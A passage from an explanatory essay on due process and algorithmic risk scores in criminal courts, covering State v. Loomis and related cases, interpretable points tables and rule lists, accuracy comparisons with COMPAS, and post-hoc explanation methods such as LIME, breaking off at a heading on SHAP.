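| The entries and the weights | R. can show that the estimate falls to 49% | R. can question the 0.9, but has no evidence against it |
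| The entries, the weights and a local study | The same | R. can show that the estimate should be 49% |

Each row lets R. make an argument that the row above did not. The table leaves out a third kind of error, where the estimate is right for people with R.'s entries but R. is unlike most of them. The weights also help R. contest this kind of error. If R. has a job starting on Monday, the lawyer can say that a job would subtract 0.5 and lower the estimate to 51 percent, and then argue about the rest.

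The government, here the county, has an interest in protecting the public, getting defendants to court and holding hearings quickly. Printing R.'s entries and five weights would take half a page. R. can't become older or undo three arrests, which weakens the common worry that defendants will game a published formula. A local study would cost more, because someone has to match past scores with later arrests, but one study would cover everybody. The supplier's wish for secrecy is a commercial interest, and it counts for the government only if the county can't get a decent tool on open terms.

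On these facts, the test favours giving R. the entries and the weights. It probably wouldn't give every defendant an expert hearing on the whole model at a first court appearance, because the same experts would repeat the same evidence each morning. A court could hear that challenge once and apply the result to later cases. The burden would be much greater for a neural network, because R. couldn't work out from its weights what to dispute.

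### The right to accurate information at sentencing

If a court later convicts R., two older Supreme Court decisions become relevant. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), a Pennsylvania judge read out the record of a man who had no lawyer, joked about a stolen saxophone, and sentenced him. But a magistrate had dismissed the saxophone charge, and courts had acquitted the man of two other offences on the judge's list. The Supreme Court held that sentencing someone on materially false assumptions about his record violates due process. It also refused to assume that the items the judge had stressed had not affected the sentence.

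In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge imposed the death penalty partly on the basis of a background report, some of which neither side's lawyers had seen. The main opinion found a denial of due process because Gardner had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the undisclosed information. R. could deny the missed court date by proving that it was someone else's, or explain it by admitting it and producing the hospital records. To explain a fact usefully, R. has to know what the court took it to mean.

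Wisconsin's court of appeals built on *Gardner* in *State v. Skaff* (1989). It reasoned that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a background report, so a judge can't refuse as a matter of course to show it to the defendant. The state's supreme court repeated this reasoning in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), then had to decide whether it extends to a secret formula.

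### State v. Loomis

In early 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Loomis denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing. The judge did so after finding the state's account of the shooting more consistent with the facts.

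A corrections officer prepared a background report on Loomis and attached a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis*.

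Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge couldn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused and said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The case then went to the state's supreme court, where Loomis made three due process claims.

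Loomis first argued that he had a right to accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of his score because its maker, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, thought the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could check each answer. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

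Loomis's situation matches the second row of R.'s table. He could have corrected the 12 if it was wrong, but nobody could have told him whether the correction would lower a risk score.

The second claim was that a court must sentence the individual, while COMPAS describes groups. The court largely agreed that COMPAS describes groups. It quoted a corrections department guide saying that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. R. is also young and unemployed. But the department expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about a tenth of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. It held that a score could contribute to an individual sentence as long as it wasn't the deciding factor.

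Loomis's third claim was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The two sides couldn't agree how it did so, because the method was secret. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court decided that either way, using gender made the scores more accurate. It added that Loomis had not proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on gender. This was hard to prove because the judge had seen the scores as three bars and could not know what gender contributed to them.

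So the court allowed COMPAS at sentencing, with limits. Judges may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set conditions. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it can't be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every background report with a COMPAS score now has to include those limits and five cautions:

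- The company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and can't pick out a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool places too many minority offenders in the higher categories.
- The comparison group is a national sample, and nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population.
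- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Harvard Law Review comment argues that these cautions would do little. They don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge can't tell how much to discount the score. A judge in R.'s case who reads that studies "have raised questions" still doesn't know whether to treat the 63 percent as 60 or as 40. The cautions also do nothing about psychological pressures such as anchoring, in which people's judgments stay close to a number they have already seen.

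Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction she thought the opinion blurred. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the court repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool, although in her view it "needed all the help it could get."

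### A score that made no difference

The court upheld the sentence largely because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* calls this reasoning a paradox. A secret score has no purpose if judges may use it only when they would reach the same result without it, but if it might affect the result, defendants need to be able to challenge it. Rane makes the same objection.

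A partial answer is that evidence can be useful in general without changing the result in a particular case. A second witness who confirms what a camera already shows is still worth calling, but an appeal court may reasonably decide that a mistake in that testimony did no harm. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

But the answer doesn't help defendants for whom the score does matter. The court must have expected there to be some, since it approved using low scores to keep people out of prison. Someone who goes to prison but would have been diverted with a lower score is there partly because of the score, even if the judge never treats it as a reason for imprisonment. That person has a much stronger reason than Loomis to want to see the formula, which is also kept secret from them.

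The evidence that the score had no effect was also weak. It was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and a judge influenced by anchoring might not know it. At sentencing, the judge had named the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. In *Townsend*, the Supreme Court had refused to assume that points a judge emphasised were harmless. The Wisconsin court could correctly reply that the points in *Townsend* were false, whereas nobody had shown that Loomis's score was wrong, but secrecy was a large part of why nobody could show it.

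Loomis took the case to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in June 2017. That left the Wisconsin ruling in place, but the Court did not endorse it, and courts in other states remain free to disagree.

### The AI victim in Arizona

In September 2026, an Arizona court overturned a sentence without knowing exactly how an AI output had affected it. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him spoke to the court and forgave Horcasitas. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Pelkey's sister wrote the words. The judge praised the video, called the forgiveness genuine, and imposed ten and a half years. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at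 sentencing* reports that this was a year more than prosecutors wanted.

The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but ordered a new sentencing. Brown (2026) summarises the reasoning in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*. Real footage of Pelkey in the video was permissible. The synthetic part was unreliable because it presented his sister's ideas about what he would have said as coming from him, and telling the judge that AI had made it didn't fix this. The court couldn't establish precisely how the video changed the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on the video and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Horcasitas won the new sentencing even though he hadn't objected at the time, which made the appeal harder.

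A lawyer challenging a risk score could use two parts of this ruling. The court didn't require Horcasitas to prove how many months the video had added to his sentence. Defendants in Loomis's position could never meet a similar requirement for a risk score. The court also held that a disclosure can't make unreliable material acceptable, whereas the Wisconsin court relied on written cautions to address doubts about COMPAS.

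The comparison shouldn't go much further. Pelkey never said those words, whereas a risk score draws on real records and, if someone has tested it, may predict quite well. Everyone in court could also understand how his sister had made the video, and explaining the software would not have made it any less unfair. *Horcasitas* also does not address whether a defendant may see a formula. It helps a defendant most when nobody has shown the tool to be reliable and the judge said on the record that the score mattered.

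### What Walls was refused

A Kansas court ruled for a defendant who wanted to see the details behind his risk score. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and an assessor scored him on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire about risk and needs. According to Brookings, the sentencing court let him see only a cover page summarising his general scores and refused to show him the questions, the answers or the points for each. It then placed him on a closely supervised form of probation that it generally used for moderate- or higher-risk offenders.

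In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and sent the case back. It held that without the full assessment, Walls couldn't challenge the accuracy of the information behind his probation conditions. The decision is a memorandum opinion, which Kansas courts don't treat as binding precedent.

Walls won and Loomis lost, but the two rulings are compatible because Loomis already had his questions and answers, which Walls had to go to court to get. A judge could accept both rulings and conclude that due process entitles defendants to see the entries but not the weights. How much the entries explain depends on the tool. An LSI-R assessor adds up the items to get the total, so someone with the completed form and its points can follow the whole calculation. The completed COMPAS form doesn't show how the score is calculated. A rule that defendants may see "the assessment"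 would therefore give a full explanation to a defendant assessed with the LSI-R but only a partial one to a defendant assessed with COMPAS, even if both had the same amount of liberty at stake.

### Whether a black box can give notice

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, argues that a government violates due process when it uses a black box to take away someone's liberty, because the person never learns which factors counted. "A black box system offers no notice," he said in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026). He argues that the law doesn't change when officials hand a task to software. A judge who refused to say why someone was staying in jail would violate that person's rights, and so does a court that can't say why because the reasons are inside a machine. Garrett wants governments to use interpretable models, which show the factors and the weight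 of each, and to test them in realistic conditions.

He extends the argument to investigations. Francisco Arteaga became a robbery suspect after facial recognition software matched his image with security footage, and he spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while fighting for information about the system. A false match can deprive someone of their liberty even if prosecutors never mention it at trial.

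Garrett's claim that a black box gives the defendant no notice is too strong for some black boxes. Loomis had notice of 21 facts about himself and of the judge's other reasons, and if those other reasons settled the sentence, he had notice of what mattered. The claim is most convincing when the decision rests mainly on the output, as when a face match is the main reason for an arrest or a judge cites only the risk label.

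Rane goes further and concludes that AI in its current form can't guarantee due process, so governments shouldn't use it for decisions that require it. Disclosure would have been enough for older scoring tools, Rane argues, because they were merely secret, but even the developers of large modern models can't explain them. Rane is especially worried about language models, because they can write fluent explanations of their decisions that are often false.

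One of Rane's main examples is *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho for cutting their care budgets. The state calculated the budgets with software it called a trade secret. The developers had built the model from 733 records after throwing out more than half their data, and the state estimated that the model would give 15 percent of people too little. The court rejected the secrecy claim and found the state's notices inadequate because people couldn't work out why their budgets had fallen and so couldn't challenge the cuts.

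The Idaho plaintiffs won their challenge to a budget cut, but Loomis lost even though his freedom was at stake. This is probably partly because Idaho's software set the budget, so the state had no other reason to offer for the cut. In Wisconsin, a judge decided the sentence and could give reasons other than the score. Adding a human decision-maker can therefore make an opaque tool easier to defend in court without making it any easier for the defendant to contest.

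Rane's two main examples support the complaint about secrecy better than the larger claim that AI and due process are incompatible. Idaho's tool ran on a spreadsheet, and the record in *Loomis* doesn't show what kind of model COMPAS was. Rane also accepts that people can inspect a regression or a small decision tree if its owner publishes the details. By that standard, people could inspect R.'s tool as soon as the company released five numbers. The larger claim is much stronger for a deep network.

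### Are inputs, scores and validation enough?

The argument for giving defendants less explanation is that they should check the facts about themselves and specialists should check the formula. R. knows where R. was on the day of the missed hearing, which is the sort of fact a court might get wrong, but has no special knowledge of whether a missed date should add 0.6 or 0.4. The *Loomis* majority took roughly this position, which has the advantage of being inexpensive.

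Even so, defendants need the weights to make good use of what they know. A bail lawyer with ten minutes and a list of 21 answers has to choose which ones to investigate. In R.'s case, deleting one wrong arrest would leave the estimate at 55 percent, while deleting the missed date would remove the label. Once the lawyer finds the mistake, the judge will also want to know whether it matters.

Rane's comparison with Coca-Cola partly supports the other side. The company keeps its formula secret but still has to print the ingredients and a nutrition label. The list of questions Loomis had was something like an ingredients list, which doesn't include the recipe. The closest thing to a nutrition label would be test results showing how often people with each score go on to reoffend.

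The stronger argument for less disclosure is that validation protects defendants better than explanation does. Validation means comparing a tool's estimates with what people later did, preferably in the place that uses it. A study can show that a tool exaggerates the risk of everyone under 23, and correcting that error helps thousands of people, including those who never had a lawyer with time to ask about the tool. An explanation wouldn't reveal the error, because R. could memorise the whole formula and never suspect that the 0.9 should be 0.3.

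The studies the *Loomis* court cited reached different conclusions about COMPAS, and their results varied by state and by scale. A New York study found the recidivism scale satisfactorily accurate. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's own offenders, but a 2010 study called it reliable. In the 2010 study, the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. A value of 0.70 means that when a person who reoffended is randomly paired with one who didn't, the first will have the higher score about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A tool can therefore meet the standard and still rank many people in the wrong order.

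A study of averages also can't detect one person's clerical error. Suppose 1,000 defendants have R.'s entries, but clerks have given 20 of them someone else's missed court date. Those 20 have a true risk of 48.8 percent, and the other 980 have a risk of 63.4 percent. Researchers following all 1,000 would expect about 631 rearrests, compared with 634 if every record had been right. A difference of three is too small for a study to detect, so the tool would pass. All 20 would still have the wrong label, and only they would be likely to notice, if someone told them that the date counted.

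Local validation and an explanation therefore reveal different mistakes, so a court can't substitute one for the other. Loomis had neither the weights COMPAS used nor a local study. Wisconsin had used COMPAS statewide since 2012 but had not finished testing it statistically on its own population when the court approved the use of his scores.

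## Choosing a model whose reasoning can be read

Loomis could check his 21 answers, but not how COMPAS used them. A court that has not yet chosen a tool can avoid this problem by picking an interpretable model, where a person can directly read which factors it uses and how it combines them. Buyers mostly worry that such a model will predict less accurately. Researchers have found little or no loss of accuracy for risk scores, but much less is known about face recognition.

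### Points tables, rule lists and additive models

Many courts already use points tables. Each fact about a defendant earns a whole number of points, and a second table converts the total into a probability. Dividing every weight in R.'s formula by 0.05 gives this one:

| Item | Points | R.'s points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 18 | 18 |
| Each prior arrest | 7 | 21 |
| Missed court date on record | 12 | 12 |
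| In work | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | 51 |

| Total points | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 51 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rearrest within a year | 12% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 73% |

R.'s estimate is still 63 percent, because only the units have changed. The "high risk" label applies above 40 points. R.'s lawyer can see without a calculator that R. is 11 points over that cutoff, so only a correction of at least that much would remove the label.

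Agencies tend to prefer smaller numbers, which require rounding. In units of 0.3, youth would add 3 points, each arrest 1 and a missed date 2, a job would subtract 2, and the label would apply from 7 points. R. would have 8 points and keep the label. With a job, R. would have 6 points and lose it, but under the original formula R. would still have it, at 51 percent. Someone aged 30 with six arrests, no missed date and no job would get the label under the first table (42 points) but not under the rounded one (6 points).

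Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding the weights of a regression tends to lose accuracy. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, instead has a program search directly for the whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that best fit past cases, with a penalty for every item the table uses. One table produced this way has only five items. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 on release, a point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, and a point for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or over. If none of R.'s three arrests was under a local ordinance, R. would have 2 points, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance of arrest within three years of release. R.'s 63 percent is for one year, so the two figures don't conflict.

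A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader takes them in order and stops at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced a list from ProPublica's Broward County data that amounts to this:

1. Men aged 18 to 20: predict arrest within two years.
2. Anyone else aged 21 to 23 who has two or three priors: predict arrest.
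3. Anyone else with more than three priors: predict arrest.
4. Everybody who is left: predict no arrest.

If R.'s three arrests count as priors, R. stops at the second line of the list. The lawyer has only two facts to check, and an error about the missed court date can't matter because the list doesn't use it. But the list gives only a yes or no, so a judge can't tell a borderline case from a clear one.

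CORELS, the program that found this list, looks for the list with the lowest total of its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program calculates the best total that an unfinished list could still reach. If that is worse than the total of a list it already has, it drops the unfinished list and every list that extends it. When there are no lists left to try, the remaining list is provably the best of its kind for the cases in the data.

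An additive model adds up one contribution per factor, as R.'s formula does, but each factor can have a curve instead of a single weight:

log-odds = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + …

A version called a GA2M also has a few terms for pairs of factors, such as age and arrests. To read the model, someone finds the defendant's place on each curve and adds up the heights. In R.'s formula, every arrest adds 0.35. A curve might instead add 0.6 for the first arrest, 0.3 for the second and 0.15 for the third. R.'s three arrests would still add 1.05, so the estimate would stay at 63 percent. But if one arrest turned out to be a mistake, the estimate would fall only to 60 percent, compared with 55 percent under the original formula.

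### The right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that courts and legislatures should presume that AI in criminal cases must be interpretable, and should make the government justify any exception. The rule would cover investigations as well as trials, whenever the output could help convict someone. To justify an exception, the government would need something like a compelling state interest, such as a national security reason for keeping part of a model secret, and independent researchers would still have to vet the model. The government could also try to show that a black box performs far better than any interpretable model. Garrett and Rudin don't argue that courts should use AI in the first place.

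Rudin had earlier proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well, and that selling one anyway would count as false advertising. Putting the burden on the government rather than on sellers seems better suited to criminal justice, because the government chooses the tool and detains the defendant.

Part of the argument for a readable model is that criminal records contain many mistakes and gaps, which are harder to notice inside a black box. Virginia's sentencing commission found that 45 percent of the cases it examined had no record of the defendant's gender, and 68 percent of larceny cases had no recorded value for the stolen items. The FBI used faulty figures in its DNA match statistics for more than fifteen years. According to Garrett and Rudin, lawyers and researchers couldn't detect the errors because the FBI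 hadn't published the statistics.

An interpretable model also helps a judge account for what the model leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already reflects that seriousness will give it too little weight.

A judge can read a points table to see what counts toward a score. The New Mexico version of the PSA has a 13-point scale for new criminal activity. It gives 3 points for a charge that was already pending, 2 for being 22 or younger, 2 for a past sentence of incarceration, and up to 6 for convictions and missed court dates. The current charge and old arrests that did not lead to a conviction add no points. If R. missed court within the past two years and has no convictions or pending charges, R. would have 3 points out of 13. R.'s lawyer could reasonably ask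 why the county's own tool gives those old arrests 21 of R.'s 51 points.

### Do interpretable models predict as well?

If black boxes predicted rearrest much better than readable models, the government could often justify using one. Researchers usually compare risk tools by their AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of rearrested people a tool correctly flags against the share of other people it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a rearrested person scores higher than someone who wasn't rearrested. The 0.70 standard in the California study of COMPAS is an AUC.

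Suppose three people who were later rearrested had estimates of 63, 55 and 41 percent, and two who were not had 49 and 12 percent. Matching each rearrested person with each person who was not rearrested gives six pairs. The rearrested person has the higher estimate in every pair except 41 against 49, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all the estimates would not change the AUC, even though R. would drop to 32 percent and lose the label. A tool with a good AUC therefore ranks people well, but its percentages could still be wrong.

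*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* used a simpler measure, the share of yes-or-no predictions that were correct. Over ten rounds of testing, Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 percent, so both were wrong about a third of the time. The difference in accuracy is too small to be a reason to prefer a rule list, but a rule list is free and fits on an index card, while COMPAS is secret and reportedly uses up to 137 inputs.

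Other researchers have found much the same. *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which a regression using only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. People recruited online, given seven facts about each defendant, were right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS.

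The 2026 article also compares a GA2M with several black boxes, including a neural network, using 6,172 of the Broward County defendants. The models were fitted to the records of 4,629 people and tested on 1,543 whom the county had screened later. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.71, and the black boxes had between 0.70 and 0.72. The article describes the outcome as reoffending within two years, but the county had screened the test group between July and December 2014 and the records ended in April 2016, so nobody in that group had a full two years in which to be rearrested. This probably affects the absolute figures more than the comparison, since the shortened period was the same for every model.

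*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) makes the broadest comparison of interpretable and black-box models. It predicts six kinds of reoffending over both six months and two years, using records from Broward County and the state of Kentucky. No black box did significantly better than the interpretable models on any of the twelve tasks. The interpretable models also generally beat COMPAS and the PSA, though some of that advantage may come from fitting them to local records. Models fitted in one place did worse in the other, so a county can't safely adopt a model from elsewhere just because it is easy to read.

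An interpretable model still has to be well made. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) found that points tables were as accurate as the best black-box models for many purposes, but that two older methods for building decision trees, CART and C5.0, were less accurate. A supplier who compares a new neural network only with a tree built by one of these older methods will overstate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model.

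These findings are not fully independent, because Rudin is an author of three of the five studies and four of the five use records from the same Florida county. But Rudin had no part in the 2018 and 2026 studies, and the Kentucky data support the same conclusion. The case for a readable model is strong when predicting rearrest from ages and criminal records, though a county should still compare models on its own cases.

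Rudin suggests that simple models do so well because the data are limited, so a great many models fit them about equally well and at least one is likely to be simple. Having so many models also means that equally accurate ones can disagree about the same person, a problem called predictive multiplicity. Without the missed court date, R. would lose the label under the county's formula, but the Florida rule list would still predict an arrest. Even if the two were equally accurate overall, the county's choice between them would then decide whether R. has the label.

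### Faces and DNA mixtures

All of this evidence comes from data in tables. For images and sound, Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best method. They argue that a network can still be interpretable if its designers build it to show its reasoning, and in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) they extend this claim to face recognition and DNA mixtures.

Their main example for images is a network that identifies birds. It compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts of its training photographs, such as the head or chest of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks have been as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But a bird classifier has a fixed list of species and many photographs of each, while a police search has to pick out one stranger from a huge database, often using a blurred still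 and perhaps a single photograph of each candidate. The bird results are a good reason to try building an interpretable face search, but only weak evidence that it would be as accurate as the best black boxes.

The models in DNA software are easier to interpret. Statisticians know exactly what each parameter in a probabilistic genotyping model stands for, according to *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024). The main obstacle for a defendant is therefore secrecy, and free open-source programs that avoid this problem already exist. But a model can be readable and still be unreliable for some samples. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president found that tests supported the method only for mixtures of DNA from up to three people, in which the smallest contributor provided at least 20 percent.

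Durán and colleagues agree that nobody can say what the parameters of a face-comparison network mean, but they think an expert can still be justified in relying on the network. The expert runs it on many pairs of photographs taken in conditions similar to those in the case, some showing the same person and some two different people. If a score like the suspect's is far more common among the same-person pairs, that score is evidence that the suspect is the person in the image.

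Durán and colleagues don't think high accuracy is enough. In 2016 two researchers reported that a program could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces about 95 percent of the time. Durán and colleagues reject the program because no scientific theory connects facial features with crime, whereas everyone knows that faces carry information about identity. They also want a method to have trained practitioners and a scientific consensus behind it.

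This is a good defence of a careful laboratory comparison between two images, but a much weaker one of a detective who runs a search and looks at the top result, because the detective probably hasn't tested the software on similar images. Some people in the justice system would also reject the general approach. In interviews reported in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, two participants didn't expect courts to exclude opaque algorithms completely, but a third thought courts should exclude results from any system whose design nobody could understand.

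An opaque face match is in one respect more tolerable than an opaque risk score. The match is a claim about the past, so an alibi or a phone record can show that it is wrong, while nobody can check today whether R. will be rearrested next year. But police may make the arrest before anyone looks for an alibi. Garrett and Rudin regard local bans on police face recognition as appropriate until an interpretable system exists. Such bans would prevent some wrongful arrests, but police would also lose correct leads.

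### Trade secrets, gaming and biased arrests

Future risk tools might analyze police reports or interview recordings rather than tables, and neural networks have an advantage with text and sound. Garrett and Rudin would let the government use a black-box model in such cases, along with some explanation of its outputs, if the government could meet a high burden of showing why an interpretable model wouldn't do.

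Companies object that they can't sell a model that anyone can copy. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court accepted this argument when it refused to let independent scientists review DNA software. Rudin concedes that publishing simple models would destroy the profits of companies that charge for each prediction, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model. Rudin also accepts that a disclosure rule might drive companies away from areas where they would have been useful. That seems a small risk for rearrest scores, because universities and charities already produce good ones. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it, so it may not need a new model.

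Another worry is that people will game a published table, but R. could change only the entry for work. R. could get a job, which would be good, or pretend to have one, which a phone call to the employer could expose. Even a real job would leave R. at 41 points, one over the line. Officials may have more room to manipulate the result. An officer who knows that each arrest adds 7 points can raise someone's score by arresting them, even if no court convicts them. But staff who work with a secret tool may also learn which entries matter, leaving only the defendant uninformed.

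The objection that interpretable models still rest on biased arrest data is harder to answer. If police stop people more often in R.'s neighbourhood, R. gets 7 points for an arrest that someone elsewhere would have avoided. Showing those points in a table doesn't make them fairer. Using fewer factors may not help either. Wang and colleagues cite research on COMPAS in which a model based only on age produced a similar racial gap in errors. People can also find such a gap without an interpretable model, as ProPublica did with COMPAS without seeing how it calculated its scores.

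An interpretable model lets people see where a gap might come from and argue about it. R.'s lawyer could ask why arrests without convictions should count. If none of R.'s three arrests had led to a conviction and the county stopped counting them, R. would have 30 points, or 38 percent. Refitting the model would probably change the other weights too, however. In Kentucky, Wang and colleagues counted only charges that led to convictions. In Florida, that would have reduced their sample from 1,954 people to 1,297, so they counted every charge. Convictions also depend partly on whom the police choose to stop, so excluding arrests without convictions removes only some of the bias.

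Some corrections also make a model less accurate. In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, setting thresholds so that Black and white defendants had the same rate of false alarms reduced accuracy from 66.9 to 64.2 percent. It also raised the share of reoffending Black defendants whom the model missed from 33.5 to 42.8 percent. Even with an interpretable model, someone has to decide whether equal false alarm rates justify the additional errors.

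### What a buyer or judge can check

The easiest test is to score a few real defendants by hand. If R.'s printed total isn't 51, someone entered a fact wrongly or the published table isn't the model the software runs. A buyer considering a black box should ask how its AUC compares with that of a modern points table or additive model, with both fitted to the same local records and tested on people whose records the developers hadn't used. The supplier should also state what the tool predicts, over what period, and who chose the threshold. A judge who inherits a tool can ask the agency for the same information.

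Some products are interpretable only in name. These are signs to look for:

- The supplier lists the factors but not their weights, which is roughly what Loomis got.
- The table has too many rows. Wang and colleagues classed some ordinary regressions as non-interpretable because they could have so many terms. The 2026 GA2M could include up to ten paired terms, each with its own chart, which is a lot for a bail lawyer to read in ten minutes.
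- One of the rows is itself a secret score. If R.'s table had a row for "attitude, 0 to 20 points" and a black box supplied the number, the lawyer could add up the total without knowing where much of it came from.
- The reasons come from a second model that imitates the first. This is a post-hoc explanation, and it may name factors that the real model never used.
- A face recognition system highlights the parts of the image it relied on, but doesn't show what it compared them with. A glowing patch around the eyes tells a suspect where the software looked, and nothing about why it chose that suspect over the next person on the list.

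## Explaining a black-box output and checking that the explanation is true

An official who has only a black-box model can still use a separate method to produce an explanation of its output afterwards. The best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. With each, the official changes some of a person's entries, runs the model again and records the new output, without needing to see inside the model.

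The easiest way to judge these methods is to test them on a model whose workings are known. Suppose the supplier has sealed R.'s tool, so the official can enter facts and see a percentage but not the weights. We can then compare each explanation with the real formula to check whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple additive model that imitates the black box for people similar to the one in question:

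1. Make altered copies of R., each with some of R.'s entries switched off.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record the estimate.
3. Make each copy count for more the closer it is to R.
4. Find the additive model that best reproduces the estimates, and report what it adds for each factor.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z and π(z) is how much that copy counts. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from R. and σ controls how quickly distant copies lose influence. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which might rule out explanations with more than a few factors.

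R.'s case is small enough to work through in full. Switching off R.'s youth, arrests and missed date in every combination gives eight versions of R., all without a job. In this example, each change halves how much a version counts.

| Version of R. | Counts for | Tool's estimate | LIME's imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 63% | 62% |
| No missed date | 1/2 | 49% | 49% |
| Aged 23 | 1/2 | 41% | 42% |
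| No arrests | 1/2 | 38% | 39% |
| Arrests only | 1/4 | 28% | 29% |
| Under 23 only | 1/4 | 25% | 26% |
| Missed date only | 1/4 | 20% | 19% |
| None of the three | 1/8 | 12% | 6% |

The imitation starts at 6 percent and adds 23 points for R.'s arrests, 20 for age and 13 for the missed date. It closely matches the tool for R. and for anyone who differs from R. in one respect. For someone with none of the three factors, it gives half the tool's figure, so the official shouldn't use it to explain that person's score.

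Most models have too many entries to try every combination, so LIME usually draws copies at random, often thousands. Two runs can therefore give different explanations of the same output. Somebody also has to decide how close a copy must be to the original to count. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows straight lines fitted to a wavy score curve around a single point. The line slopes up or down depending on how wide a stretch of the curve is used, so the same factor can seem to raise or lower the score.

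LIME can still uncover serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that was 94 percent accurate at telling online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A court could use LIME in the same way to find out that a tool relies on something irrelevant, such as a file number.

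### SHAP

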